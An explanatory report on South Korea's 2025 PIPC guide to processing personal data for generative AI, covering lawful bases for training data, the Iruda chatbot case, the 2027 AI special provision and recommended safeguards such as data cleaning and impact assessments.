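# South Korea's 2025 guide to personal data processing for generative AI

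## What the guide is and where it came from

On 6 August 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, published a guide to processing personal data when developing and using generative AI, which produces text, images or other material at a user's request. In it the PIPC explains how the country's general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), applies to these systems, from the decision to build or buy one to its daily operation. The guide was the regulator's first of this kind, according to MLex's *South Korean regulator issues first privacy guidelines for generative AI use, development* (2025), a summary of the official announcement. An English release, "The PIPC Sets Out Personal Data Processing Criteria for Generative AI", followed on 14 August, according to the PIPC's *Notice / Press Release* list.

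### The law and the technology

PIPA governs how companies and public bodies collect, use, share, store and delete personal data. Personal data is information about a living person that can identify them, either directly, as a name or photograph can, or when combined with other information that is easy to obtain. The controller is the organisation that processes the data for its own purposes and is responsible for it under PIPA. A controller needs a lawful basis for each use, which is a ground in the Act such as the person's consent or a contract with them.

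The PIPC investigates breaches and can fine controllers. *South Korea Sets AI Standard*, a 2025 article by the law firm Baker McKenzie, put the maximum fine at 3% of global annual revenue for controllers that fail to secure data adequately. The PIPC's *What's New* page lists a record fine of KRW 624.681 billion against the online retailer Coupang for data breaches.

PIPA applies to pseudonymised data but not to anonymised data. Pseudonymised data cannot identify a person without additional information. For example, a hospital pseudonymises its records when it replaces patients' names with codes and keeps the key. Anonymised data can no longer reasonably identify anyone.

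Most of the guide concerns large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Training adjusts the numerical settings inside the model, sometimes in ways that let it reproduce passages from that text later. Few organisations train such a model from scratch. Many pay to use another company's, or take a published model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Others use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model looks up documents in a database and uses them in its answer. The choice affects where personal data end up. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on customer-service transcripts may embed its customers' details in the model itself. If it uses RAG instead, the transcripts stay in the database, but the model can still copy those details into an answer to the wrong person.

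Consent works well when an organisation can tell people why it wants their data, get their answer and then keep to the stated purpose. Generative AI makes this difficult in several ways. Developers scrape training text from the open web in bulk and can't practically ask everyone who appears in it. Companies also want to improve models with text that customers typed for another purpose, such as getting a refund. And a finished model may repeat personal data from its training or infer something sensitive about a person. *PIPC Issues Guidelines on the Processing of Personal Information* (2025), a summary of the guide by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, lists this risk.

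### The policy direction of August 2023

The PIPC first addressed these problems together on 3 August 2023, when it announced a policy direction for the safe use of personal data in the age of AI. In the Korean announcement, *신뢰 기반 인공지능 데이터 규범, 첫 발 떼다* (2023), it noted that organisations were increasingly processing data in ways the people concerned had not foreseen, including by using public information and by collecting data through self-driving cars and service robots. Sales in the Korean AI industry had grown from 1.9 trillion won in 2020 to nearly 4 trillion in 2022. Companies entering the market complained that they could not tell whether their use of data broke the law, and there had been no separate criteria for AI until then.

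The PIPC chose to regulate by principle, reasoning that the technology changed too fast and used data in too many ways for detailed rules. Its chairperson, Koh Haksoo, argued that practical efforts to minimise intrusions on privacy mattered more than an unconditional pursuit of zero risk. Since nobody could remove every risk in advance, the PIPC would assess a company's precautions by how much effort the company had made to reduce the risks.

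The PIPC drew its principles from existing interpretations, decisions and court cases, and arranged them by the stages of an AI project:

- In planning, developers were to build privacy protection into the design and work with the organisation's privacy staff.
- For data collection, the PIPC distinguished ordinary personal data, publicly available data, video and biometric data. It accepted that developers of large language models might have to use some publicly available data.
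- For training, it confirmed that organisations could use pseudonymised data for AI research and development without fresh consent, provided they guarded against anyone re-identifying people by linking datasets.
- Once a service was running, the PIPC expected openness and respect for individuals' rights, but it left the details of both for later guidance.

The policy direction also gave companies ways to get answers before launching a product. The PIPC planned an AI privacy team to interpret the law case by case, and a prior adequacy review, in which a company and the PIPC work out together how a planned service can comply with PIPA, in principle within 60 days of the application. If the company properly carries out the agreed measures and circumstances stay the same, the PIPC does not penalise it. A public-private policy council, with members from AI companies, universities, the legal profession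 and civic groups, was to help write guidance for particular fields. *AI에이전트 시대, 프라이버시보호는?* (방, 2026) reports on a meeting of the council's second term in September 2026, where the subject had moved on to AI agents.

The 2023 timetable had no guide to generative AI as such. It listed narrower subjects, including pseudonymising images and speech, transparency, synthetic data (artificial records with statistical properties similar to those of real ones) and publicly available data. The PIPC had scheduled the guide on publicly available data for March 2024 but published it on 17 July, according to Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, ‘AI 개발서비스를 위한 공개된 개인정보 처리 안내서’ 배포* (2024). By then the PIPC had also looked at how the large companies were handling the data.

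### The review of language-model companies

In November 2023 the PIPC and the Korea Internet & Security Agency began a preliminary inspection of companies that developed large language models or offered services based on them. The inspection ended in formal recommendations on 27 March 2024.

Reports of the inspection give different numbers of companies, most likely because they describe different stages of it. In February 2024, Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Conducts Personal Data Self-Determination Rights Audit for AI Developers* reported that about ten companies were under inspection, including Naver, Kakao and Google. The recommendations went to six companies. MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024), which summarises the PIPC's official statement, names them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Naver and Wrtn, a Korean AI company. A machine-assisted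 English article, Asia Business Daily's *Can AI Company Employees See My Conversations with the Chatbot?*, also counts six but lists "Lunit Technologies" instead of Wrtn, apparently a mistranslation of the Korean name.

The six generally met PIPA's basic requirements, but the PIPC found specific shortcomings. One was that training data could include credit card numbers and resident registration numbers, the state-issued identification numbers that Koreans use in dealings with government and business. Asia Business Daily reported that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta had not done enough to remove these numbers before training. The PIPC recommended stronger protection at each stage of a service and decided to send the companies the addresses of web pages where it had detected Koreans' exposed personal data. Developers could then exclude those pages, though the list covered only pages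 the authorities had already found.

Another shortcoming was that users had little means of knowing that people read their conversations. Companies employed reviewers to read questions and answers and turn them into datasets for improving the model. Users might type in sensitive details or paste in whole emails, assuming that only a machine would process them. The PIPC recommended that companies tell users clearly about human review and make it easy to delete what they had entered.

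The inspectors also found that services built on the same underlying model differed in how well they prevented leaks of personal data. The company that turned a model into a product therefore shared responsibility with the model's developer, because it had made its own choices. MLex lists further recommendations that fit this finding: a way for users to report inappropriate answers, fuller information on how the company processes personal data, and a process for promptly fixing weaknesses in both the service and the model.

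### How the PIPC drafted the guide, and for whom

Work on the guide began early in 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Companies Urged to Reduce Personal Data Risks*, the PIPC drafted the guide through internal review and consultation with outside experts, discussed the draft with the public-private policy council and at a plenary meeting of the commission, and finalized the public version in July. It presented the guide at an open seminar on generative AI and privacy in Seoul on 6 August.

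Industry's complaint had changed little since 2023. GRC Report's *South Korea’s Privacy Regulator Steps In to Bring Order*, a trade article, describes months of conversations in which start-ups, larger developers and service providers told the PIPC that they could not see how the privacy rules applied to them. The regulator now had more material for an answer, and it drew on its enforcement cases, prior adequacy reviews and regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test a new service under a temporary exemption from existing rules. Some of the guide's advice follows closely from the 2024 findings, such as the advice that developers delete, pseudonymise or anonymise resident registration numbers and card numbers before training.

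The guide is for organisations that use large models as well as the few companies that build them. Lee (2025), in *South Korea's first privacy guidelines for gen AI*, noted that the PIPC addressed both model developers and service providers, and Shin & Kim listed both public institutions and private organisations among the guide's audience. Asia Business Daily expected the guide to be most useful to businesses that use a commercial service such as ChatGPT or fine-tune an open-source model. These businesses have the least control over how the original developer trained the model, but PIPA applies to them once they process personal data with it for their own purposes.

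### The four stages

The PIPC organised the guide around four stages in the life of a system. In the first, purpose setting, an organisation defines what the system is for, who will use it, how people might foreseeably misuse it and what its technical limits are. It then identifies a lawful basis for using the personal data involved. The organisation defines the purpose first because whether it may legally reuse its customers' data depends on how the new purpose relates to the original one, which is impossible to judge while the new purpose is vague.

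In the second stage, strategy, the organisation chooses between a commercial AI service, a publicly available model and a model of its own, and decides whether to train the model further. It also plans how to check data quality and manage the risks. Shin & Kim report that the PIPC advises a privacy impact assessment where a project involves sensitive data or personal data on a large scale. This is a structured review of how a project uses personal data, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risk.

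The third stage, training and development, covers safeguards in the data, the model and the surrounding system, including any database connected through RAG. The fourth, deployment and management, begins with tests before release and continues for as long as the system runs. The organisation publishes an acceptable use policy, gives people a way to report harmful output and responds when they exercise their rights under PIPA. The PIPC assigns oversight of all four stages to the chief privacy officer (CPO), the person responsible for an organisation's personal data protection.

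The 2023 policy direction also had four stages: planning, data collection, training and service. The 2025 guide no longer has a separate stage for collection and adds one for choosing a development route. It still addresses collection under purpose setting, where it discusses the lawful basis for scraped data. The new arrangement probably reflects a change in the market. For an organisation that rents or downloads a model, the first large privacy decision is which model to use and on what terms.

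### Its place beside PIPA and the AI Framework Act

Baker McKenzie note that the guide is not legally binding, but expect it to influence the PIPC's investigations. The guide combines interpretation of PIPA with recommendations that go further than the Act. For example, PIPA requires a controller to have a lawful basis, and the guide helps it choose one. Publishing an acceptable-use policy is among the additional measures that Shin & Kim describe as supplementing the statutory duties. According to Baker McKenzie, privacy impact assessments were mandatory for the public sector but only recommended for private companies.

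The guide reflects a judgement that existing law can cope with generative AI if the regulator explains it well enough. But in a consultation on reforming the privacy framework, opened in August 2026, the PIPC (2026) wrote that robots, drones and smart glasses raise issues that existing law cannot deal with. An amendment to PIPA with a special provision for AI development takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야* (박, 2026). The PIPC still treats the guide as part of its current policy. In a July 2026 release, the PIPC (2026) listed it, alongside a December 2024 risk management model, among the measures it had taken to reduce legal uncertainty.

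In January 2025, South Korea also enacted a general AI statute, the AI Framework Act (sometimes translated as the AI Basic Act), which took effect in January 2026. Its duties are separate from PIPA's. Shin & Kim, writing before it took effect, described it as requiring management systems to keep AI reliable and safe. A company that complies with the Framework Act still needs a lawful basis under PIPA before it trains a model on its customers' messages. PIPA applies only where an organisation processes personal data, so training a model entirely on anonymised records could fall outside it, though the company could still have obligations under the Framework Act.

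## Lawful bases for training on public data and on users' data

### Setting the purpose

PIPA ties each lawful basis to a purpose, and the PIPC wants that purpose to be specific, clear and lawful, according to Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*. "Developing AI" is too vague because a bank could use it to describe an assistant that explains loan products to branch staff, a model that scores loan applicants or a chatbot that it sells to other companies. These projects need different data and expose customers to different risks, and customers can't tell from the phrase which one the bank means.

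The guide's purpose-setting stage covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, which is what people are likely to do with the system outside its intended use. For the loan assistant, the intended use might be answering staff questions about the terms of current products, and a foreseeable misuse might be an employee asking about a neighbour's debts. Once the bank has written down both uses, it can see that the assistant needs product documents and some sample questions but no customer's account history.

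### Public data and legitimate interests

For data scraped from the web, the 2025 guide follows the PIPC's 2024 public-data guide. A developer can rely on legitimate interests, the lawful basis in PIPA Article 15(1)(vi), if its interest clearly outweighs the rights of the people in the data.

The 2024 guide defines publicly available personal data as data that anyone can lawfully access. Shin & Kim list websites, blogs, Wikipedia, publications, broadcasts and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Information about a person counts even if someone else published it, as in a newspaper report. Private conversations and posts that only some people can see do not count. The guide covers running a service as well as training a model, because users type personal data into prompts and receive it in answers. It also applies to foreign developers that offer services to people in Korea or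 process their data in a way that affects them.

A controller has to satisfy three conditions:

- **Legitimate purpose.** The interest must be lawful. Commercial interests qualify, and the controller can add wider benefits to society. The PIPC advises it to state the purpose as concretely as possible.
- **Necessity.** The processing must be necessary for that interest, substantially related to it and within a reasonable scope. The PIPC advises developers to set criteria for collecting training data beforehand and to leave out material with little connection to the project.
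- **Balance.** The controller's interest must clearly take priority over the individual's rights. Relevant factors include the nature of the data, how widely they were available, how the developer processes them, whether the person could have foreseen the use and what means they have of exercising their rights.

PIPA requires the controller's interests to "clearly" override the individual's, so at least on paper, the individual prevails in a close case. Under the similar basis in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the controller fails only if the individual's interests override its own. The 2024 guide softens PIPA's test by allowing a controller to tip the balance with safeguards, such as filters on the model's output. The guide doesn't require every measure it lists, but Shin & Kim advise companies to adopt the measures actively because it is usually unclear whether a company meets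 the conditions without them.

Suppose a start-up wants to train an assistant on public blogs and forums to answer questions about home repairs. Its purpose is commercial, but the assistant could also benefit people who can't afford a tradesman. To meet the necessity requirement, the start-up should collect the questions, advice and corrections that users posted, but exclude their profile pages and the phone numbers in their signatures, which it doesn't need. The balance also looks favourable, because people who post repair advice on an open forum expect strangers to read it, and the model can learn how to fix a tap without learning who explained it. If the start-up also removes names, skips sites that refuse scraping and gives people a way to object, it has a good case.

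The case becomes much weaker if the start-up adds a feature that identifies forum members and summarises everything they have written. The posts are still public, but the company would now be compiling profiles of people who only wanted to explain how to fix a tap. The earlier assessment wouldn't cover this, so the start-up would have to do a new one. Asia Business Daily noted a related warning from the PIPC that indiscriminate scraping can infringe people's rights even when the data are public.

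Since the company does the weighing itself, it can't be certain that the PIPC will later agree. *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), published by the government-funded Korea Legislation Research Institute, argues that relying on the European version of legitimate interests leaves developers unsure whether they have broken the law. The Korean guides reduce the uncertainty with criteria and examples, but they can't settle a particular case in advance.

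### Health data in a web scrape

Suppose the scrape picks up a blog post in which a woman, under her own name, describes her treatment for breast cancer. PIPA treats health data as sensitive data, along with data on matters such as political views and sexual life. Article 23 prohibits a controller from processing sensitive data unless the person has given separate consent or a statute requires or permits the processing. Legitimate interests is not one of these exceptions, so it can't replace consent even if the balance of interests favours the controller.

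A developer scraping millions of pages has no such consent and may not know that the post is there. It can avoid patient forums and filter out medical details linked to named people, but filters miss some of them. For example, a mother's account of her son's diagnosis may contain no obvious medical term, and the son didn't publish it himself.

The 2025 guide's advice on treating identification numbers before training applies to sensitive data too. Baker McKenzie add that pseudonymisation or anonymisation should follow immediately after collection. This greatly reduces the harm, but collection is itself processing under PIPA, and read strictly, the Act offers no clear basis for collecting sensitive data even if the developer deletes it an hour later. Since 2023 the PIPC has judged companies by their efforts to reduce risk, so it would probably treat a developer that screened its sources and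 deleted the sensitive data it found far more favourably than one that kept everything. Even so, more favourable treatment in enforcement would not give the developer a lawful basis for the collection.

### Four routes for users' data

An organisation is in a stronger position with its own users' data because it already had a lawful basis for collecting them, but it has to work out whether that basis extends to training. Shin & Kim set out several routes in order, and an organisation needs the later ones only if training goes beyond the original purpose.

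An organisation can keep its existing lawful basis, whether consent, a contract or legitimate interests, if training falls within the purpose for which it collected the data. For example, a translation app might train on users' corrections to improve its translations if it told users that it collected them for this purpose. Baker McKenzie advises companies to check whether their current consents and contracts cover AI training.

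**Additional use.** Article 15(3) allows use without new consent for a purpose reasonably related to the original one. Article 14-2 of PIPA's Enforcement Decree, the regulation that fills in the Act's details, tells the controller to consider four factors:

- whether the new purpose is related to the original one
- whether the person could have foreseen the new use, given how the organisation collected the data and how such data are normally processed
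- whether the new use unfairly harms the person's interests
- whether the organisation has taken security measures such as pseudonymisation or encryption

A retailer might have transcripts of customers asking for refunds. Using them to train an assistant that handles refund requests is closely related to the original purpose, and customers might well expect it. If the retailer removes names and card numbers first, it has a plausible argument for additional use. Using the transcripts to train a general-purpose chatbot to sell to other companies is much harder to defend, because customers have no reason to expect it.

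Under Article 28-2 of PIPA, a controller can process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest. PIPA's definition of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded research, so companies can also rely on this provision. Article 58-2 exempts anonymised data from PIPA.

Spreadsheets are easier to de-identify than conversations. A company can replace a customer number with a code, but a customer who describes an unusual accident in a small town may be recognisable without a name. The PIPC published criteria for pseudonymising unstructured data, such as images and free text, in February 2024. For some projects, thorough de-identification removes what the model was supposed to learn, and this became the main argument for changing the law in 2026.

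**Article 18(2)** provides a separate basis by listing the cases in which a controller may use data beyond the original purpose. The most useful for a private company are new consent from the person and a specific provision in another statute. New consent is the clearest basis, but many former customers won't answer the request.

### The Iruda case

The PIPC had ruled on the reuse of private chats four years before it published the guide. The Seoul start-up Scatter Lab ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, that analysed emotions in users' conversations on KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service. It used those conversations to build Iruda (also called Lee Luda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. *South Korea*, an analysis by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that Iruda attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month.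 Users complained about its racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and the resulting press coverage led the PIPC to open an investigation on 12 January 2021.

Scatter Lab used 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from about 600,000 people without their prior consent, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. On 28 April 2021 the PIPC found eight violations of PIPA and ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won (then about US$92,900), according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Of this, 55.5 million won was a penalty surcharge and the other 47.8 million was an administrative fine. It was the first time the government had penalised a company for indiscriminately using personal data in AI.

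Scatter Lab's use of the chats would be hard to justify under any route in the 2025 guide. The apps' terms mentioned "new service development", but the PIPC decided that users could not have foreseen Iruda from that phrase, so the use went beyond the original purpose.

Additional use became available in August 2020, partway through the period in question. It would have suited this case poorly, because analysing a couple's messages for one of them has little to do with training a public chatbot. The potential harm was also serious, since Iruda could repeat intimate lines to strangers. Pseudonymisation might have helped, but the PIPC found that Scatter Lab had not removed or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in the chats before training. The remaining option was new consent, which the company did not obtain. Even if its users had consented, their consent would not clearly have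 covered the friends and partners they were messaging.

Some of the people affected also sued. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on 12 June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

### The AI special provision

From 9 March 2027, controllers will also be able to develop AI, without new consent, using personal data they have neither pseudonymised nor anonymised, if the PIPC approves the project first. They must have collected the data lawfully, so unlawfully scraped data won't qualify. The National Assembly passed this AI special provision on 20 August 2026, merging two bills from early 2025, and the government promulgated it on 8 September as Act No. 21910.

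The PIPC's Korean and English announcements differ on whether the use of raw data must meet both of two conditions or only one. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), an unofficial translation, joins the conditions with "or": pseudonymised or anonymised data are inadequate, or the use is necessary for AI development in the public interest. Taken literally, this would let a company use raw data for any commercial product that pseudonymised data couldn't support. The Korean release requires both conditions, as 방's *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과* (2026) reports, and so does the statute.

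장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야*, describes the test in the promulgated Act. It must be difficult to develop the technology with anonymised or pseudonymised data. The project must aim to promote the public interest, protect the interests of the individuals or third parties, or promote a wider social interest. The risk of infringing people's privacy must be markedly low. The organisation also needs strengthened safeguards and the PIPC's approval.

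#### Why industry wanted it

Self-driving vehicles provide the clearest argument for training on unaltered data. Besides faces and number plates, a system that learns from street video has to recognise people's posture, small movements and position relative to cars, which help it predict whether someone is about to step into the road. Heavy blurring can destroy that information. Similarly, altering a voice to hide the speaker may remove the features that a fraud detector needs.

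Until now, companies have had to use the regulatory sandbox for such projects. Exemptions normally last two years and can't exceed four, which is awkward for a product a company hopes to keep improving. 권 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, describes three recent exemptions: video from trauma rooms (where many patients are unconscious), unblurred video for delivery robots, and a service that checks calls for the voice characteristics of phone fraudsters. 권, a patent attorney, accepts that all three serve the public but points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers never applied to join an experiment.

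#### Privacy objections

Civil society groups opposed the bill on broader grounds. 안 (2026), in *개인정보 침해 우려…'AI 예외주의' 반대 국민청원*, reported on a petition to the National Assembly, posted on 18 June, against letting AI companies use original personal data without consent. The petitioner argued that "AI development" was a vague standard that would let companies use people's faces, voices and fingerprints. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the lawyers' group Minbyun and the Digital Justice Network objected that the bill undermined the principles that organisations should collect as little data as possible and use it only for the stated purpose. The Digital Justice Network also complained that companies would have no duty to notify people before or after using their sensitive data, and predicted that other industries would ask for their own exceptions.

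KLRI was broadly sympathetic to reform but also had doubts. It noted that some asked why companies needed a second system for raw data when they could already train on pseudonymised data. It also reported doubts about whether anyone could judge "public interest" concretely. A profit-making project can qualify if it brings social benefits, and most companies can describe some social benefit of their product. But KLRI thought most controllers would find it very hard to prove that anonymised or pseudonymised data wouldn't be enough. If the PIPC applies that condition strictly, the provision will be narrow despite the loose wording about social benefit.

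#### The built-in safeguards

The PIPC is to decide a new type of application within 30 days, and one that resembles an earlier case within 15. This makes the first decisions especially important, because later applicants will model their projects on them. KLRI warned that the PIPC would need more staff and technical expertise to review applications properly and supervise projects afterwards.

If a project poses a high risk and uses sensitive data or identifiers such as resident registration numbers, the applicant has to assess the risks beforehand and plan how to reduce them. The PIPC can attach conditions to its approval and check compliance periodically. It can restrict the processing if a company obtained approval dishonestly, breaks the conditions or fails to start within six months without good reason.

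Companies must describe their use of the provision in their privacy policies, and the PIPC must publish information on how the scheme is operating. This only partly addresses the complaint about notification, because a pedestrian filmed by a delivery robot is unlikely to know which company runs it, let alone read its privacy policy.

이 (2026) reported in *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고…안전조치·심의절차 구체화* that the PIPC published a draft enforcement decree on 23 November 2026 and invited comments until 4 January 2027. Under the draft, an organisation would have to put a named person in charge and destroy the data once it no longer needed them, according to 박. It would also have to control access strictly. The details could still change before March, and until then companies have only the existing routes and the sandbox.

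### The consultation on consent

The special provision adds an exception to a law that still relies heavily on consent. The PIPC set up a reform task force on 30 July 2026, and in August it began to ask whether that reliance makes sense. It took proposals from the public, companies, academics and civic groups from 6 to 31 August.

The PIPC gave several examples of where consent works badly. People get so many requests that they agree without reading them, which gives them little control. Medical researchers who want to share pseudonymised data with colleagues abroad must meet extra requirements for cross-border transfers, and can't practically go back to the patients for consent. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user, pose a newer problem. An agent booking a trip may pass personal data to an airline, a hotel and another company's agent, in an order that nobody knew when the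 user made the request. Asking for consent at every step would undo the convenience of using an agent, but users who gave a single broad consent at the start would know very little about what they were agreeing to. The PIPC concluded that agents need a new way of assigning responsibility.

It promised to announce a reform plan by the end of 2026. As of early December, it did not appear to have done so.

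## Safeguards when choosing, training and building a system

### Three ways to obtain a model

Once an organisation has a purpose and a lawful basis, it has to decide where its model will come from. The PIPC distinguishes three routes: using a commercial service over the internet, downloading a ready-made model, and developing one from scratch. A hospital that wants to draft discharge summaries from doctors' and nurses' notes could take any of them.

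A hospital that uses a commercial service to summarize patients' notes sends those notes to the provider's computers. It can't change how the provider trained the model or inspect the servers, so it depends heavily on the contract. For sensitive data, the PIPC recommends enterprise services that don't keep customers' data or train on it by default, according to Baker McKenzie. Without such terms, the notes could stay on the provider's servers and end up in the training data for its next model.

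Consumer accounts can have much looser terms. 장재영 (2025), in *생성형 AI의 위협과 개인정보 자기통제권 보호 방안*, noted that DeepSeek's privacy policy covered prompts, uploaded files, chat history and typing patterns. An enterprise licence does not protect patients whose doctors paste notes into their own accounts, so the hospital also has to give staff an approved tool and forbid others.

Under PIPA's outsourcing rules, the hospital remains responsible as the controller after it signs a contract with the provider. It must limit the provider's use of the notes in writing and supervise the provider. If the provider also trained its own products on the notes, it would be using them for its own purposes. The hospital would then need a lawful basis for giving patients' health data to a third party, and it's hard to see what that could be without separate consent. PIPA's rules on cross-border transfers also apply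 if the provider processes the notes abroad.

**Ready-made model.** Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical settings that training produces. The hospital can download these and run the model on its own servers, so the notes never have to leave its network. But it then has to secure the servers itself and accept a model whose training data it didn't choose.

Baker McKenzie lists two duties of care for this route: verifying the origin and legitimacy of the training data, and promptly installing updates and security patches. Verification is difficult because many developers describe their training data only in general terms. A hospital can favour a developer that explains its sources, but it usually can't check the explanation. Installing updates is more practical but still takes work. A commercial provider can fix a weakness for all its customers at once, but a hospital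 using a downloaded copy has to replace it to get the fix. If the hospital has fine-tuned the old version, it may have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the new one.

If the hospital fine-tunes the model on patient notes, anyone who gets a copy of the weights could also try to extract patients' data from them.

**Self-developed model.** The hospital is responsible for every stage, from the first training on large amounts of general text to monitoring after release. It must justify and clean each source of data and can't blame another developer's choices. But it also knows what went into the model and could, for example, leave out all web pages about named patients. Few hospitals could afford this, so most will choose between the other two routes. For a summariser, it makes sense to start with an existing model as it is and fine-tune it only if the summaries aren't good enough.

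### The privacy impact assessment

For sensitive or large-scale data, the PIPC advises a privacy impact assessment whose three steps adapt the existing procedure to generative AI, according to Shin & Kim.

1. **Map the data flow.** The organisation traces personal data from collection through training to the model's output. The hospital would include less obvious copies, such as server logs, backups and the corrected summaries that doctors send back to improve the system.
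2. **Identify the risks.** These include ordinary ones, such as a stolen password, and ones specific to generative AI. The model might reveal a patient's notes, let someone infer a diagnosis that the patient never disclosed, or invent an allergy. The invented allergy is a privacy problem as well as a medical one, because it puts false health data in a real person's record.
3. **Plan improvements.** The organisation chooses measures for each risk. To catch invented allergies, the hospital could require a doctor to compare every summary with the original notes before signing it.

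PIPA requires the assessment from public institutions whose records exceed certain thresholds. The Enforcement Decree, as translated in Prighter's *Article 35*, sets the threshold at 50,000 people for files containing sensitive or identifying data and 500,000 where an institution matches one file with another. The PIPC gives a general threshold of one million. A public hospital that compiled a training file from 60,000 patients' notes would therefore need an assessment. With 5,000 patients, it would fall below the threshold for sensitive data, but the PIPC's advice would still apply.

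A private hospital has more freedom because Article 33(11) of PIPA, which appears in Prighter's *Privacy Impact Assessment*, calls on private controllers to make active efforts to carry out an assessment where their processing threatens people's privacy, but does not oblige them to complete one. By contrast, the risk assessment that the AI special provision requires for some high-risk projects will bind both public and private applicants.

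A month after publishing the guide, the PIPC added AI criteria to the privacy impact assessment for public institutions. The criteria took effect on 5 September 2025 and cover both the training and development of AI systems and their operation and management, according to MLex's *South Korea adds AI-specific privacy checks to impact assessments for public institutions* (2025). Assessors now check the legal basis for using the data, among other things. A private hospital could use the same criteria voluntarily.

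### The December 2024 risk management model

The PIPC had already published a method called the AI Privacy Risk Management Model on 19 December 2024. It spent a year developing the method, reviewing Korean and foreign literature and interviewing companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Unveils AI Privacy Risk Management Model*. The method also covers systems that classify people or recommend products, while the 2025 guide covers only generative AI.

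Shin & Kim set out its four steps: establish what kind of AI the organisation is using and for what, identify the risks, measure them, and choose measures to reduce them. Measuring means judging how likely and how serious each risk is, whether the organisation can accept it, and which risks to tackle first. The three-step impact assessment has no separate stage for this, so the two methods work well together. In the hospital, a summary that mixes up two patients might be rare but dangerous, while a misspelt street name might be common and harmless. The hospital would need to measure these risks, not just list them, to decide where to spend its money.

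The PIPC recommends starting the assessment at the planning stage and repeating it periodically, because a system's uses and the threats to it change. A summariser that a hospital assessed for discharge letters might later be used to produce reports for insurers, with different readers and consequences for patients. The PIPC also advises organisations that use another company's model to decide early who is responsible for what.

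Many measures in the 2024 model reappear in the 2025 guide, including tracing the sources of training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and adding safeguards through fine-tuning. Neither document is binding, but IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* advises companies to treat such guidance as mandatory, because the PIPC routinely rewards companies in its enforcement orders if they can document that they followed it.

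### Which safeguards PIPA requires

The PIPC groups the guide's safeguards into data, model and system levels. PIPA requires controllers to keep personal data secure but largely leaves the choice of technique to them, so a recommended measure can be the practical way to meet a legal duty.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude pages that refuse scraping | Use of data against a publisher's stated wishes | Recommendation |
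| Remove or mask resident registration numbers | Identity theft | Specific treatment recommended; PIPA bars use without a specific legal basis |
| Remove or mask account and card numbers | Fraud | Recommendation |
| Check for poisoned, biased or inaccurate data | Sabotage, and unfair or false output | Checks recommended; accuracy is a general PIPA principle |
| Fine-tuning and alignment | Disclosure in answers | Recommendation |
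| Privacy-preserving training | Memorisation of individual records | Recommendation |
| Protection against extraction | Recovery of training data by attackers | Techniques recommended; security is a PIPA duty |
| Access control | Unauthorised use by staff or outsiders | PIPA duty |
| Input and output filters | Personal data in prompts or answers | Recommendation |
| Extra protection for RAG | Retrieval of records for the wrong person | Access limits are a PIPA duty; further measures recommended |

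PIPA spares a controller the penalty surcharge for a leak if it had taken all the security measures the law required. Records showing that the hospital followed the guide would help it prove that it had taken them. Baker McKenzie goes further and argues that following the guide gives a company an affirmative defence, which is too strong if it means that non-binding advice can excuse a breach of PIPA.

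The potential savings have grown with the maximum fine, which was previously 3% of revenue. Since 11 September 2026, it has been 10% for repeat violations within three years that are deliberate or grossly negligent, and for serious incidents affecting at least ten million people, according to Shin & Kim.

### Preparing the data

The PIPC advises developers to leave out public content whose publisher has explicitly refused scraping. This helps the developer's case for legitimate interests, but it only partly protects the people in the data. A forum that permits scraping may still contain posts whose authors would object, and a newspaper's choice doesn't reflect the wishes of everyone in its articles.

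The PIPC's advice to remove or mask identification and card numbers also covers account numbers, according to Asia Business Daily. These numbers are useful to criminals and add almost nothing to a language model. The law is especially strict about resident registration numbers. A controller needs a specific legal basis to process them, and the person's consent isn't enough. A hospital may have to hold the numbers for insurance claims, but that doesn't entitle it to train a model on them.

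Software can find numbers in a fixed format fairly easily. Clinical notes, like customers' conversations, can identify someone without a name or number. The hospital would therefore need people to check a sample of the cleaned notes, and it would still miss some cases.

In its 2024 model, the PIPC also recommends removing duplicates. AI models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. This matters in hospitals because doctors often copy yesterday's note into today's and change a few lines, so a patient who stays for three weeks may have the same paragraph in the file twenty times.

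Other safeguards concern data quality. In data poisoning, someone plants corrupt material in the training data to change the model's behaviour. Checking where the data came from and who could edit them makes this harder. Bias and inaccuracy usually arise without an attacker. If a mistaken diagnosis stayed in the notes after a doctor had ruled it out, the model might learn to repeat it. If most of the notes came from one ward, the summaries might be worse for patients elsewhere.

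### Training the model and resisting extraction

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. The hospital could train it on examples in which it declines to give one patient's details to someone asking about another. This is a form of alignment, training a model to behave as its developers intend. It makes disclosure less likely but doesn't necessarily remove the information from the weights, so an attacker may still be able to extract it.

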